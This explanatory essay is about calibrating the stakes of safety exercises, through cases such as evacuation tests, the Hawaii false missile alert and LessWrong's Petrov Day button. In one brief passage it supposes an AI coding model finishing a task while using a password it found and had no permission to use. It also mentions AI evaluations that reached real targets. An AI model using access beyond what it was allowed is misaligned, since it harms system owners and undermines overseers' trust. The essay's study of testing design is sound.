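# Setting the stakes of a safety exercise: enough to test trust and reliability, at a risk worth taking

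## What a safety exercise with real stakes is

A safety exercise is a planned drill or test of how people, an organisation or an AI system act when something could go wrong. Offices hold fire drills, aircraft makers practise evacuating cabins, banks pay specialists to break into their computers, and AI companies put their models in situations where the models could do damage. The planner must decide how much to put at stake. If everyone in an office knows that the alarm is a drill, the exercise shows that they can find the stairs, but not what they would do if they were afraid, in smoke, and unable to use the nearest exit. A drill with a real fire would show that, but it might kill someone.

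*Volunteer Fire Fighter Dies and Two Others Are Injured During Live-Burn Training* (2002), a report by NIOSH, the US institute for research on workplace safety, describes a drill in New York State on September 25, 2001. Volunteer fire crews were to rescue two colleagues from the upper floor of an empty duplex that its owner planned to demolish. The two lay in a bedroom under a ping-pong table, playing fire fighters trapped by a collapse. One of them was 19, had joined a few weeks earlier and had no formal training. The plan called for smoke from a barrel in a back bedroom. While a colleague upstairs was still trying to get the barrel to smoke, the instructor lit a foam mattress downstairs, next to the open staircase. Flames climbed the stairs within seconds, and nobody had yet run out a hose. The 19-year-old died of smoke inhalation, and two others were injured. An assistant chief was later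 convicted of criminally negligent homicide, according to Fire Engineering's *NIOSH Releases Report on NY Live Burn Training Fatality Investigation*.

The actual stakes of that drill, meaning what people stood to lose if it went badly, were two lives. Very little of that risk produced any information. The drill tested the rescuers, who had to find a way in through the apartment next door, and a mannequin under the table would have served them equally well. A dummy was already standing in for a missing baby. Other exercises are harder to fault, because the same conditions create both the danger and the information.

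### From the tabletop to the working system

When thinking about stakes, it helps more to sort exercises by how close they come to the real event than by how much effort they take. Emergency planners tend to sort them by effort. *Continuum of Exercises*, from the US disaster agency FEMA, runs from seminars and other discussions, which need the least commitment, to full-scale exercises, which need the most.

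A tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an imagined emergency, is the furthest from one with real stakes. The State of Tennessee's *Exercise Types* lists checking plans and rehearsing concepts among the uses of tabletop exercises. For example, a hospital's managers might spend a morning working out who would move which patients if the power failed at night. They don't move any patients during the exercise, and they risk nothing worse than embarrassment.

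In a simulation, such as a flight simulator, the participants have to act, but in an artificial setting. In *Enhancing Egress Drills*, Gwynne, Boyce and colleagues (2017) say flight simulators have one large advantage over fire drills. Pilots also fly real aircraft, so a trainer can compare the same pilot in both settings, at least for routine flying. Hardly anyone can compare how an office worker behaves in a drill and in a real fire.

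An announced drill uses the real place and real people, who know that it is coming. One example is the evacuation demonstration for new airliners, which US rules introduced in 1965. Volunteers leave a full cabin in real or simulated darkness, using no more than half of the exits. Since 1967, the time limit has been 90 seconds.

An unannounced drill adds surprise. For the dissertation *Pre-Movement Times in UCL Heritage Buildings*, Todd (2019) ran monitored drills without warning at University College London to measure how long people took to start moving towards the door after the alarm. Warning them would have spoiled that measurement. But Gwynne, Amos and colleagues (2020) warn in *The Future of Evacuation Drills* that frequent drills can teach people to assume that an alarm means a drill. Even people who had no warning may therefore feel sure that there is no fire.

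The safety exercise closest to the real event is a test on a working system while people depend on it. For example, a bank may hire a red team to attack the network its customers are using. A red team attacks a system to show its owner how well the defences hold. The attack differs from a real one only in the attackers' intentions. If it goes wrong, it can harm third parties, in this case the customers, who never agreed to take part.

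Danger does not rise steadily along this scale. The New York drill was a small training session, and a mattress made it lethal. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* singles out props and special effects as a safety issue in full-scale exercises, for much the same reason. A bigger exercise does not always reveal more, either. Gwynne, Boyce and colleagues describe a study by Berlin and Carlström, who observed 19 joint exercises of emergency services. The scenarios followed a fixed script, and the crews carried out actions they already knew and did not feel tested. They had almost no way to fail, which left them little chance to learn from mistakes.

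There is some data on how closely ordinary drills resemble ordinary emergencies. *Where Drills Differ from Evacuations* (Kinateder, Ma and colleagues, 2021) compared 93 planned drills with 23 unplanned evacuations of Canadian office buildings over four years. The two differed in timing and outcome, including the total time people took to get out. The size of the gap is uncertain because records of both kinds of event are often incomplete, but last year's drill time is still a weak basis for predicting how long an evacuation would take in a fire.

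### Reliability and trustworthiness

An exercise can test reliability and trustworthiness, which are different qualities. Reliability means doing the task correctly despite a heavy workload, surprises and time pressure. Trustworthiness means not abusing a power or an opportunity, even when there is something to gain from it.

A bookkeeper may close the company's accounts to the penny on the worst night of the year, yet have spent months paying invoices to a firm she secretly owns. She is reliable, but nobody should trust her. A new volunteer firefighter may be trustworthy enough never to steal from a burned house but not yet reliable, and he puts his crew in danger when he fumbles his mask the first time he meets smoke.

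The two need different tests. The bookkeeper works well under pressure, so a tighter deadline would not expose her. Her employer would have to give her a chance to steal when she believes nobody is watching. The fire fighter has to be tested in smoke and under time pressure, because a ring left on a table would show only that he is honest. Advice to "make it more realistic" is therefore poor until someone has said which quality is in question. One task can test both qualities in an AI model that writes software. The model may finish the job correctly but, along the way, use a password it found and had no permission to use.

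Fire drills and cabin evacuations test almost only reliability. A red team can test reliability by sending the accounts department a forged invoice to see whether the staff notice, or trustworthiness by offering one of them money for a password to see whether that person will sell it.

### The lower and the upper limit

The stakes of an exercise can be too low to be informative or too high to tolerate. The informative floor is the lowest stakes at which behaviour in the exercise is still evidence about the real case. The loss ceiling is the largest loss from a failed exercise that the exercise's value can justify. Writing about cabin evacuation research, Muir and Cobbett say that any research on emergency systems has to trade realism against the physical or mental risk to participants.

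An experiment on a parked airliner in the late 1980s shows both limits. Passengers in real accidents had jammed in gangways and exits, a problem that had not appeared in certification tests of the same types of aircraft, and Britain's Civil Aviation Authority wanted to know why. *Aircraft evacuations* (Muir, Marrison and Evans, 1989) describes how a team at the Cranfield Institute of Technology seated 2,262 volunteers in a Trident jet, in groups of about 60, and varied the width of the passage to the front exits and the space between the seat rows beside the exit over the wing. Everyone received £10 for attending. In one series, the team told the volunteers only to get out as fast as they could. In the other, the first half of the group to get out also received £5 each, in cash, straight after the run.

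Without the bonus, people left quickly and in good order, and every run was completed. With it, they climbed over seats, fell, trapped their arms and legs, and tore their clothes. At the wing exit, with 18 inches between the seat rows, the thirtieth person took an average of 37 seconds to get out without the bonus and 54 seconds with it.

The orderly runs would also have misled anyone designing a cabin. Removing a whole row of seats beside the wing exit gave the fastest orderly time, 35 seconds. When people competed for the bonus, the same layout took 62 seconds, longer than with gaps of 13 to 25 inches, because the extra room let more people reach the exit at once than could pass through it. In the passage to the front exits, width made no statistically significant difference to the orderly runs, while the bonus runs suggested a minimum of 30 inches. Some of this contrast may be due to chance,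 as the team ran each layout only twice without the bonus. Chance is less likely to explain the blockages, which were bad enough at the wing exit to stop five bonus runs but no orderly ones.

The best evidence that £5 can partly stand in for a fire comes from survivors of an accident with smoke and fire, who watched the videos and recognised both kinds of behaviour. Their own evacuation had begun like the orderly runs and became more like the bonus runs once conditions in the cabin threatened their lives. This is one group's judgement from watching videos, and the volunteers were all fit and between 20 and 50. The researchers also saw hardly any panic, so although the money reproduced the scramble, it probably reproduced little of the terror.

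Even so, the method came close to the upper limit. The team had put ramps at the doors in place of slides, strengthened the seats, given everyone a medical examination, and kept a doctor and a fire crew on hand. They also had an abort rule, a condition set in advance for stopping the exercise. Alarms would halt any run if a real emergency arose or if anyone feared for a volunteer's safety. Besides the five runs with a jammed wing exit, the team stopped two in which someone had fallen in the path of the crowd. The rule protected people but left gaps in the data. The worst jams produced no evacuation time, so the average for the tightest seating comes only from the runs that finished. Muir and colleagues concluded that the technique works but that researchers should use it sparingly because of the hazard to volunteers.

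The certification test itself is in a worse position, because it injures people without reproducing the panic of a real fire. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reviewed the test in *Evacuation Demonstrations for Certification* (1993). Participants know that they are in no danger of burning, so they don't panic. Even so, 166 of 2,571 people (6.5 percent) were injured in seven demonstrations between 1972 and 1980, and 212 of 3,761 (5.6 percent) in twelve more between 1981 and 1991. The regulator got only one run per aircraft, which gave it no way to estimate the margin of error, and the participants were fitter than the passengers on an ordinary flight.

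For an evacuation test, there may be no level of risk that is high enough to be informative and still acceptable. Learning what frightened passengers do requires frightening them, or at least setting them against each other, and the test already injures people without doing either. Making it safer also makes it less like a real flight. When Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) researchers tested whether small seats slow an evacuation, they left out minors, people over 60 and people with disabilities because of the hazards of a live trial, according to a review by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body. Tight rows are likely to matter most for those passengers. FAA's *Aircraft Cabin Evacuation Standards* (2022) therefore calls the results "useful, but not necessarily definitive" for the population as a whole.

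When no single exercise fits between the limits, a designer can break the question into parts and test each where a failure would do less harm. From 1978, for example, the FAA could accept analysis and component tests in place of a full evacuation demonstration. In January 1993 the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the MD-11 was about to become the first new jetliner approved without a full evacuation down the slides. Its maker, Douglas Aircraft, argued that a demonstration without slides, together with separate slide tests, gave the same assurance. That month critics on an FAA advisory group, including the flight attendants' union, objected to a similar proposal for all new aircraft. They wrote that dropping the full exercise would lose valuable information about how the crew performs.

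## What "stakes" means: harm, temptation, penalty and belief

People who call an exercise high-stakes may mean any of four things, which designers can separate. Harm is the damage to the world if the exercise goes badly, or the actual stakes. Temptation is what the tested party would gain by misbehaving. Penalty is what that party would suffer for failing, such as the loss of a job or reputation. Belief is what the tested party thinks about the other three, and its belief about harm is the believed stakes.

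Suppose a hotel manager wants to know whether a new cleaner steals. She leaves a wallet with $100 under a bed, and a colleague plays the guest who lost it. If the cleaner keeps the money, he gains $100 and the hotel loses $100. He faces the same temptation as with a real guest's wallet, but no guest loses anything. Society is hardly worse off, because the cash has only changed hands.

The manager can change one component and leave the others alone. Putting $1,000 in the wallet increases the temptation. If the wallet belonged to a real guest and also held his only heart pills, stealing it would do more harm, but the cleaner would have no more to gain. A rule that thieves lose their jobs raises the penalty. A camera in plain view makes the cleaner believe he is less likely to get away with theft, so he will probably hand in the wallet whether or not he is honest.

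A pilot's check flight in a simulator is almost the reverse. There is nothing to steal and a crash hurts no one, but the result can affect the pilot's whole career. FAA's *Pilot Records Database and Pilot Records Improvement Act* (2021) describes a database that holds employers' and regulators' records of a pilot's performance for life. US airlines must evaluate those records before they hire a pilot.

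The same simulator can also be used without a penalty. FAA's *Flightcrew Member Line-Operational Simulations* (2015) covers simulated flights for both training and evaluation, and uses the term "no-jeopardy training". The simulator is just as safe during an evaluation, so "jeopardy" must refer to the penalty the pilot faces, not to physical danger.

A heavy penalty also gives people a reason to hide their failures. AVweb's *Overcoming Multiple Checkride Failures* reports that the captain of Colgan Air flight 3407, which crashed in 2009, had failed three check flights before the airline hired him and had disclosed only one. An airline that relies on applicants to disclose their failures therefore depends on their honesty as well as their flying skill.

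### What each kind of test has to reproduce

A test of trustworthiness needs temptation and belief, but it doesn't need harm. Honest and dishonest people act alike when there is nothing to gain, so the manager would learn nothing about the cleaner from leaving out an empty wallet.

People also act on what they believe at the time. The cleaner can't respond to the fact that the guest is an actor if he doesn't know it. His beliefs about what the money is worth, who will miss it and how likely he is to get caught have to match those he would have in the real case. Even the money could be fake, as long as it fooled him, but real cash is the easiest way to convince him, and the hotel can afford to lose $100.

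The harm comes after the decision, so the manager can let the theft happen and still prevent the damage. Once the cleaner has pocketed the wallet, the manager has the result of her test, and it would be the same if a real guest then missed a flight because of the theft.

A test of reliability has to reproduce the conditions in which competent people make mistakes, and it doesn't need temptation. In *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance*, Dismukes, Goldsmith and Kochan (2015) analysed 12 airline accidents and identified 212 crew errors. They write that pilots in an emergency have to carry out procedures they seldom practise, often with a high workload, little time and ambiguous instrument readings. The study could not separate the effects of these conditions from each other or from the effects of stress, so a designer who reproduces only one of them, such as the tight deadline, can't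 assume that it was the one that led to the errors.

Load, surprise and time pressure don't require danger. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) put 26 professional pilots in a moving simulator for eight short flights. Six of the flights included an event such as an engine failure, loose cargo, a lightning strike or a false stall alarm set off by a bird. While flying, the pilots also heard a series of numbers and had to click once for odd and twice for even, which showed how much attention they had to spare.

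When the engine failed, the pilots' accuracy on the numbers, measured against their own baseline, was about 25 percentage points worse than during a normal take-off. The more startled a pilot reported feeling, the more slowly they responded. Surprise had no measurable effect of its own, perhaps because the events were too simple to need much working out.

The simulator probably didn't reproduce fear. Chen and colleagues suspect that the pilots were less startled than they would be in a real emergency, because they knew they were safe. That could matter a good deal. Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023), in *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*, explain that a false alarm fades quickly once the brain recognises it as one, while a startle that comes with a perceived threat can turn into acute stress.

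A penalty may supply some of the missing pressure. Dismukes and colleagues say that social threats, like physical ones, can cause anxiety, and Chen and colleagues suggest that future experiments add an evaluation or an audience of peers. Neither team measured how much of that pressure an examiner in the next seat would supply.

One objection to leaving out the harm is that someone who cares about outcomes may respond to the harm itself, so a test without it would measure something else. A nurse might keep $100 she found but never take a patient's painkillers, because the patient would suffer. If the tester swaps the painkillers for empty packets and the nurse knows it, she no longer has that reason not to take them.

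This is a good objection to removing the believed harm but a weaker one to removing the actual harm, because the nurse's concern for the patient also depends on what she believes. If she thinks the packets are full, she will leave them alone for the same reason as always.

People's belief in a danger fades with repetition, as it does with fire drills, and this is a problem for anyone who designs hidden tests. The most dependable way to make people believe in a danger is to have a real one.

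Harm also gives feedback, which can change what people do next. A nurse who sees a patient in pain may put the tablets back and confess, but a tester who has secretly prevented the pain won't find out whether the nurse would have done so. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier laboratory experiment in which startling people did not impair their performance and even improved it slightly when the task was demanding. They suggest that people who sense no threat may recover quickly. If so, a test without a threat can miss the failure it was meant to find.

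So a designer can leave out the harm only while the tested party still believes it is real. In a longer exercise, that means faking its visible effects too. If the belief can't be sustained, the result applies to people who know they can do no damage, and it may or may not carry over to anyone else.

### Actual and believed stakes

The actual stakes of an exercise determine how much damage it can do, and the believed stakes largely determine how much anyone can learn from it. Stakes can be real, believed, both or neither.

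| | **Believed stakes real** | **Believed stakes not real** |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual stakes real** | Volunteers scramble out of a parked airliner for a cash bonus, knowing that they could get hurt. | A police trainee pulls the trigger of a gun that he believes is unloaded. It is loaded. |
| **Actual stakes not real** | A red team poses as criminals and offers a clerk money for a password, which in fact opens nothing. | Hospital managers sit round a table and discuss a power failure. |

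For a test of trustworthiness, the bribe is usually the best of the four. The clerk makes a real choice, and the company's data are safe either way. It can still do a little harm, since the clerk may lose sleep over the offer or feel betrayed on learning the truth.

The loaded gun is the most dangerous case because nobody knows about the danger. Volunteers who know that they could break an arm take some care, and the organisers have a doctor standing by. The police trainee will point the gun at a colleague because he believes it is unloaded. The colleague won't duck and the instructor won't shout, because they believe the same. Nobody has thought about an abort rule either, because nobody expected to need one.

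The trainee thought that nothing was at stake, so the organisers learn no more about how he would behave in a real confrontation than if he had held a plastic gun. They still run the risk of a live test. The AI evaluations that reached real targets in 2026 belong in this cell too.

Two cases that US officials investigated fit the table less neatly.

### The training fluid

In December 2014, New York's health department learned that two patients at an urgent care clinic had developed fevers while receiving saline through a drip. Both went to hospital and survived, though one developed sepsis and a serious clotting disorder. The bags contained non-sterile practice fluid, which trainees use when they learn to set up a drip on a mannequin.

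*Adverse Events Associated with Administration of Simulation Intravenous Fluids to Patients*, by Robyn, Hunter and colleagues and published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), reports that 43 clinics in 23 states bought the product between May 2014 and its recall in January 2015. None of them knew what they were buying. Two facilities had tried to order their regular saline, but the distributor's system listed it as unavailable and prompted them to pick an alternative.

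Ten of the clinics may have given the fluid to a total of 45 patients. By February 9, 2015, the investigators had reports of 25 people with adverse events, 11 of whom needed hospital care. Two patients who received the fluid died, but the investigators didn't know whether the fluid contributed.

This case resembles the loaded gun in that the clinic staff thought the bag was harmless, but they didn't think they were taking part in an exercise. They knew they were treating real patients and were wrong only about what was in the bag. The assumption that nothing was at stake was built into the product's design. Leaving the fluid unsterilised is acceptable if it only ever goes into a mannequin, but nothing prevented it from being used on patients. Anyone using the table therefore has to ask whose belief matters, and it may be the belief of someone who was nowhere near when the harm occurred. The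 case also shows that a prop can do damage after the exercise is over, or without any exercise at all.

The bag closely resembled the real product. Its label read "PRACTI-0.9% Sodium Chloride", but the words explaining that it was for clinical simulation were less than two millimetres high, and there was no warning against giving it to patients. This realism added very little to the exercise. A trainee putting a needle into a plastic arm already knows that it is practice, so a large red warning would not have spoiled the exercise. In a conference abstract under the same title, Robyn, Hunter and colleagues (2015) recommend labelling simulation products clearly and keeping them apart from clinical supplies. Filling the bags with sterile saline would also have lowered the actual stakes without changing what the trainee sees.

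### The Hawaii missile alert

On January 13, 2018, people in Hawaii received a message on their phones and televisions that a ballistic missile was on its way. The message ended with "THIS IS NOT A DRILL," but it had come out of a drill that tested reliability. Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, set out the sequence of events for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator.

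The state's emergency agency regularly ran missile drills without telling the warning officers in advance, to make them more realistic. That morning the night supervisor decided to hold one during the change of shift because responding well would be difficult then. The supervisor phoned the officers coming on duty, pretended to be the US military's Pacific Command and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but in between it departed from the agency's script and used the text of a live alert, including "this is not a drill". The day supervisor had misunderstood which shift the drill was for and wasn't there to oversee it.

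The drill had the surprise, time pressure and load that a reliability test needs, but the officers were working on equipment that could reach the public. The state's own inquiry, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), reproduces the checklist. It lists sounding the sirens, calling the counties and closing the steel doors as "Simulated", but activating the Emergency Alert System as "Actual".

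The officer at the terminal was supposed to send a test message that would stop at a federal gateway. But test and live alerts were in the same drop-down menu, and both led to the same request to confirm sending "this Alert". The officer chose the live alert and clicked yes.

Where this case belongs in the table depends on whether the officer believed the threat was real. In a written statement, he said that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise", and had taken the threat for real. Because he refused to speak to the FCC, Wiley couldn't rule out that he had known it was a drill and sent the live alert by accident, though Wiley noted that he had correctly remembered the stray sentence in the recording. Oliveira found that everyone else had clearly heard "exercise", and that colleagues said the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before. The FCC's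 final report accepted that he had believed the missile was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* (2018).

If he did, both the actual and the believed stakes were real in his case, but he was wrong about what they were. He thought that people would die unless he sent the alert, when the only danger came from sending it. Judged by what he believed, he did his job, and within about two minutes. The table's "real or not" misses this because it records only whether someone thinks that something serious is at stake. That person can be right about the seriousness and wrong about which action would cause the harm.

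Like the people around the loaded gun, his colleagues knew that it was a drill and had no reason to check which line he had selected. They found out at 8:08, when his mobile phone sounded the alert. Testifying to a US Senate committee for the FCC in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) argued that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, since only one officer thought the threat was real.

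The agency had made the same mistake as his colleagues. Oliveira counted 26 earlier runs of the checklist without a false alert, and KALW's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018) mentions six missile drills eight days before. With that record, the agency had no procedure for correcting a false alert, although its preparedness staff had already identified the need for an "all clear" message. At 8:12, staff cancelled the alert, which stopped further transmissions but did not inform the public that it was false. The correction reached phones and televisions at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert.

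Some of the remedies make drills less realistic. The FCC advised agencies to drop "this is not a drill" from exercises, label test messages clearly as tests and think carefully about how often they run drills without notice. These precautions are sensible on a live system, but when a warning officer hears "this is a test", his response mainly shows whether he can follow the checklist. It is much weaker evidence of what he would do if a missile were on its way.

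Other remedies would keep the drill realistic. The FCC recommended regular tests in a closed environment, and Oliveira asked for a separate practice computer. On such a computer, the same officer could have made the same mistake, and the agency would have learned from it without alarming the state. Some danger would have remained, because an officer who believes a missile will land within minutes can still use his own phone to warn his family.

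## The Petrov Day button: a test of trust with a small real loss

On September 26, 1983, thirty-four years before the false alert in Hawaii, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty when his early-warning system reported one incoming missile and then four more. According to Practical Ethics, a blog at the University of Oxford, he knew that the system might be unreliable and that a single missile was an unlikely way to start a nuclear war. He reported a false alarm and waited, and no missiles landed. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had triggered the warning.

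Users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI, have written about the anniversary since 2007. Some held small ceremonies at home, where anyone could end the evening for everyone by pressing a red button. In 2019 the forum's staff put a button on the website and sent personal codes to users they trusted. Any one of those codes could take down the front page for 24 hours, and the users' only task was not to use them.

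Ruby (2021), a staff member, explains in *Petrov Day Retrospective* that the aim was partly to celebrate Petrov and partly to test whether the community was trustworthy and able to cooperate, and hopefully prove that it was. The designers had fixed the actual stakes in advance. Pressing the button would take down one web page for one day, and the rest of the forum would keep working.

### Four years of the button

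Ben Pace, who ran the first exercise, gave codes to about 125 people in 2019 and thought there was a 40 percent chance that the page would go down. It stayed up, but people using seven established accounts without codes pressed the button and entered made-up ones. The button had no explanation next to it.

In 2020 Pace roughly doubled the number of holders, to about 270, and put the risk at 20 percent. He knew most of them well enough to judge their character. For about 50 others, he relied on their high karma, the score users earn from votes on their posts, and spent about five hours reading what they had written. He also favored people who used their real names, because they had reputations to protect.

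The page went down about three hours after the codes went out. Chris Leong, who held a code, had asked online whether he should press the button and hadn't made up his mind. Then he got a message from an account called "petrov_day_admin_account". It said he was one of 30 users chosen for a second stage, and that the site would go down unless five of them entered their codes within 30 minutes and 20 within six hours. Leong noticed that the first message had come from a different account. He considered asking the staff but assumed they were asleep. After about seven minutes, he entered his code.

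The sender was a friend of his who had tried the same trick on a handful of other users. At least one of them also suspected nothing, but didn't read the message until after the six hours had passed.

Pace had picked holders he trusted not to do damage on purpose, and he later wrote that he had never considered that someone might do it unintentionally. The page went down because one of the holders was unreliable under time pressure. Leong's mistake resembles the Hawaii warning officer's, if the officer's account is true. Both caused harm by acting because they believed that doing nothing would be harmful.

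In 2021 LessWrong ran the exercise with the EA Forum, a site for people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and careers. Each forum gave 100 of its users the power to take down the other. Neither site was taken down, although the head of one effective altruism organization publicly pledged to retaliate if the other side struck first. Ruby reports that 70 of the EA Forum's recipients opened the email about it, but only 30 of LessWrong's did. The tracking software may have missed some readers, but many of the 200 apparently passed the test without knowing about it.

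In 2022, the staff replaced the personal codes with one published code that anyone with enough karma could use anonymously. The karma threshold started at 2,300 and fell during the day, so more people could press the button as time passed. A programming error also let users with exactly zero karma press the button, and one of them took the page down after 2 hours and 55 minutes. The staff restored it and continued the exercise. The next morning, a badly tested change to the opt-out checkbox took the whole website offline for a while, a larger outage than the button could cause. At 5:33 that afternoon, when the threshold was 200 and 1,504 users qualified, someone pressed the button again, with less than two and a half hours of the exercise left.

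### One press is enough

Suppose that *n* people can press the button and that each does so with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the page falls with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Here is what that gives for the numbers of people in the four exercises:

| Year | People able to press | Chance of a fall if *p* = 0.1% | Chance of a fall if *p* = 1% | Result |
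|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 125 | 12% | 72% | Stayed up |
| 2020 | about 270 | 24% | 93% | Fell |
| 2021 | 200, across two sites | 18% | 87% | Both stayed up |
| 2022 | 1,504 at the second fall | 78% | over 99.9% | Fell twice, once through a bug |

If each of 270 people is 99 percent certain to hold back, the group will still fail more than nine times in ten.

We can work backwards from Pace's forecasts in the same way. A 40 percent risk from 125 people implies that about one holder in 245 would press, and a 20 percent risk from 270 implies about one in 1,200. His implied estimate of the chance that any one holder would press therefore fell about fivefold after a single quiet year. The quiet year didn't justify that large a drop, because even on his first estimate the page had a 60 percent chance of surviving it.

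The 2021 result is similarly weak evidence. About 100 people are known to have opened the email. If each of them had a 1 percent chance of pressing the button, both sites would still have stayed up 37 percent of the time.

Some holders are more likely to press than others, but the formula treats them all alike. If 269 holders would never press and the last one would press half the time, the page goes down half the time. Pace found some evidence of this kind of imbalance. Of the seven users who had typed in made-up codes in 2019, only Leong received a real code in 2020. Pace had not checked for this, and he concluded that if he had left Leong out, quite likely nobody would have pressed. Holders also don't act independently, since one false message can mislead several of them at once.

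The exercise therefore tests the choice of holders as much as their restraint. In the comments on the 2021 retrospective, Ruby wrote that the purpose was to show that there is a group of people who can be trusted with high stakes and who trust each other. A commenter replied that if the staff can choose from 10,000 members, finding 100 who don't press the button may only show that the staff can identify the 1 percent most reluctant to press it. The staff also tend to choose people they know, who probably care most about the staff's opinion. Showing that such a group exists is a fair aim, but success is very little evidence about the other 9,900 members.

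On the day of the 2022 exercise, 335 users with more than 300 karma were active, and the page stayed up until the threshold fell below 300. Ruby took this as a sign that such users don't press buttons, but admitted that one of them could have waited for a lower threshold to hide in a larger crowd. Chance and boredom also played a part. One user wrote afterwards that they and a friend had fully intended to press, but the crash caused by the bug had taken the fun out of it.

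### Little harm, little temptation and a real penalty

Many users hardly noticed the loss. Some always entered the forum through another page and learned of the 2020 outage later. One said they got more out of the page shown during the outage than they would have from the normal one.

Ruby valued a day of LessWrong at $2,700 or more, because running the site would cost about $1 million a year at market wages. A commenter estimated $300. The commenter started from $10 million of value a year, or nearly $30,000 a day, then took off 90 percent because missing one day matters little, and 90 percent of the remainder because only the front page went down. Neither figure is reliable, because running costs don't measure what people lose when they read an article a day late, and the two discounts are guesses.

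The holders' view of what the page was worth matters more for the test. Ruby conceded that its value was not obvious to them and suggested that next time, pressing the button might burn $5,000 to $10,000 that would otherwise go to a good cause. One user said this would feel much more serious, because money for charity seemed real while a website going down seemed like a joke. Another expected the plan to bring bad publicity.

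After the failure in 2020, one user argued that larger stakes wouldn't fix the exercise. They didn't know whether the outage had done more good or harm, because the discussion about it mattered more to them than a day without the front page. They still thought it was probably better not to press the button, but only because of the effect on trust and the forum's culture. The direct consequences were too small to decide the question, and the user thought it would be hard to make them large enough because "that would mean we're risking more than we stand to gain."

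According to this user, that made the exercise quite unlike Petrov's situation. Petrov defied a culture of following orders because he thought reporting the alarm would have terrible consequences. On LessWrong, the direct consequences mattered less than the culture, and people who cared about their reputation had a reason to do what the organizers wanted.

The argument is slightly too strong, because the organizers lose the stake only if someone presses the button. If that were unlikely enough, they could risk more than the exercise is worth. But to know how unlikely it was, they would already need to know how far they could trust the holders, which is what they were trying to find out.

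A better solution is to keep the harm small and increase the temptation. The wallet under the hotel bed risks only $100, and it works as a test because the cleaner can keep the money. Someone who pressed the LessWrong button gained a little amusement or the satisfaction of a protest. One commenter suggested paying $500 to the first person to press it, or giving $2,000 to a good cause if nobody did.

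The organizers replied in 2020 that they had made a destructive button and wanted to see whether people would press it, and that incentives weren't the point. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, added that it is surprisingly hard to find more than 100 people on the internet who will all leave such a button alone. That is a fair point, since mischief and boredom are real temptations on a forum, but the result doesn't show whether people would resist larger ones. When someone talked about selling codes in 2019, one of the site's administrators started thinking about a price and thought of $10,000.

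Fear of blame may explain much of the restraint. In 2020 the text by the button warned that pressing it was not anonymous, and each code identified its owner. The researcher Neel Nanda wrote in 2021 that he found it extremely easy not to press, because pressing could damage his reputation, so he didn't feel he was proving himself trustworthy. Another person with a code that year estimated about a 25 percent chance that they would have pressed to teach a lesson about the danger of well-meaning people who act alone. They held back mainly because an online discussion had shown them how much pressing would hurt them socially. By the formula above, that one person would have been a bigger risk than 200 code holders who each had a one-in-1,000 chance of pressing.

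The organizers made the button anonymous in 2022, which removed most of the penalty for pressing it. But they also let far more people press it, so the homepage going down that afternoon can't show how much the fear of blame had deterred people in earlier years.

The penalty also hit people who hadn't realized the exercise was serious. Leong had played many role-playing games, and he read the solemn email as the kind of atmospheric text that nobody takes literally. After the page went down, Habryka said he had lost a good amount of trust in LessWrong, and another user proposed taking 1,000 karma points from Leong. In 2021 an EA Forum user called Khorton, who had received a code, joked about the button on Twitter. People worried about her warned her privately that she might miss out on jobs.

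So the person being tested probably had the most to lose. Pressing the button would slightly inconvenience thousands of readers, but the person who pressed it could lose a career opportunity. Both outcomes were also hard to interpret. Someone might press because they think it is a game, or hold back to protect their job prospects, and neither choice would show whether they would abuse real power.

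Pace replied that people responsible for a shared resource should think for themselves, even if they are told that it is fine to destroy it. Ruby took more of the blame, writing, "If you had pressed the button, it would have been on me." The 2021 letter could be mistaken for an invitation to a murder-mystery party, and it didn't explain the tradition to EA Forum users who had never heard of it. Ruby still defended a serious ritual, arguing that members of the community might one day face choices like Petrov's. The EA Forum's organizer thought that nobody should suffer real-world consequences.

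Nobody had agreed to take part, either. Anyone who disliked the exercise could ignore the email, which the organizers would count as a success, or press the button and be punished. Khorton didn't press the button but promised to do so the next year unless the organizers fixed such problems. Ruby accepted the complaint. In 2022 users could opt out, and 35 did.

The last major criticism was that the exercise rewarded the wrong quality. The commenter Lethriloth wrote that Petrov was admirable because he had defied social pressure and risked his career, while LessWrong's holders had shown that under such pressure they "fall in line and do what they are told." Ruby replied that the essential thing was that Petrov hadn't pressed the metaphorical button, and that the day could also honor leaders who chose not to escalate the Cuban missile crisis. Lethriloth answered that Stalin and Mao hadn't started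 a nuclear war either, and that Petrov stood out because he judged correctly when he was uncertain and had reasons to report an attack.

Petrov may have been less of a rebel than this suggests. Another commenter, relying on Wikipedia, said that Petrov's job was to monitor the alarm system, and that he would have reported an attack if he had believed one was happening. Practical Ethics likewise offers a reading of him as an engineer who understood the limits of his equipment and did an important job well. On that reading, he passed a test of reliability. The closest LessWrong came to such a test was the message that fooled Leong, which the organizers hadn't planned. It gave him false information, a short deadline and a few clues that something was wrong.

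### Giving people a reason to press

In 2023, the staff used private messages instead of a button. The first message asked active users which virtue of Petrov Day mattered most. Of the 252 who had replied when Ruby counted, 57 percent chose avoiding actions that make the destruction of civilization more likely. A second message told people that their choice was in the minority, which was false for the largest group. It included a link, and the first person in a minority to click it would set the theme of the next year's event, whatever the majority wanted.

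Of the 181 people who received this offer, 31 (17 percent) clicked. The only temptation was to get their own way, but a much larger share gave in than had ever pressed the button. Clicking was milder than taking down a page, however, and not everyone who clicked saw it as a misuse of power. Habryka said he had clicked almost by instinct because of how the link was displayed. Another user reasoned that the most popular choice probably had no outright majority, so overruling it might suit most people.

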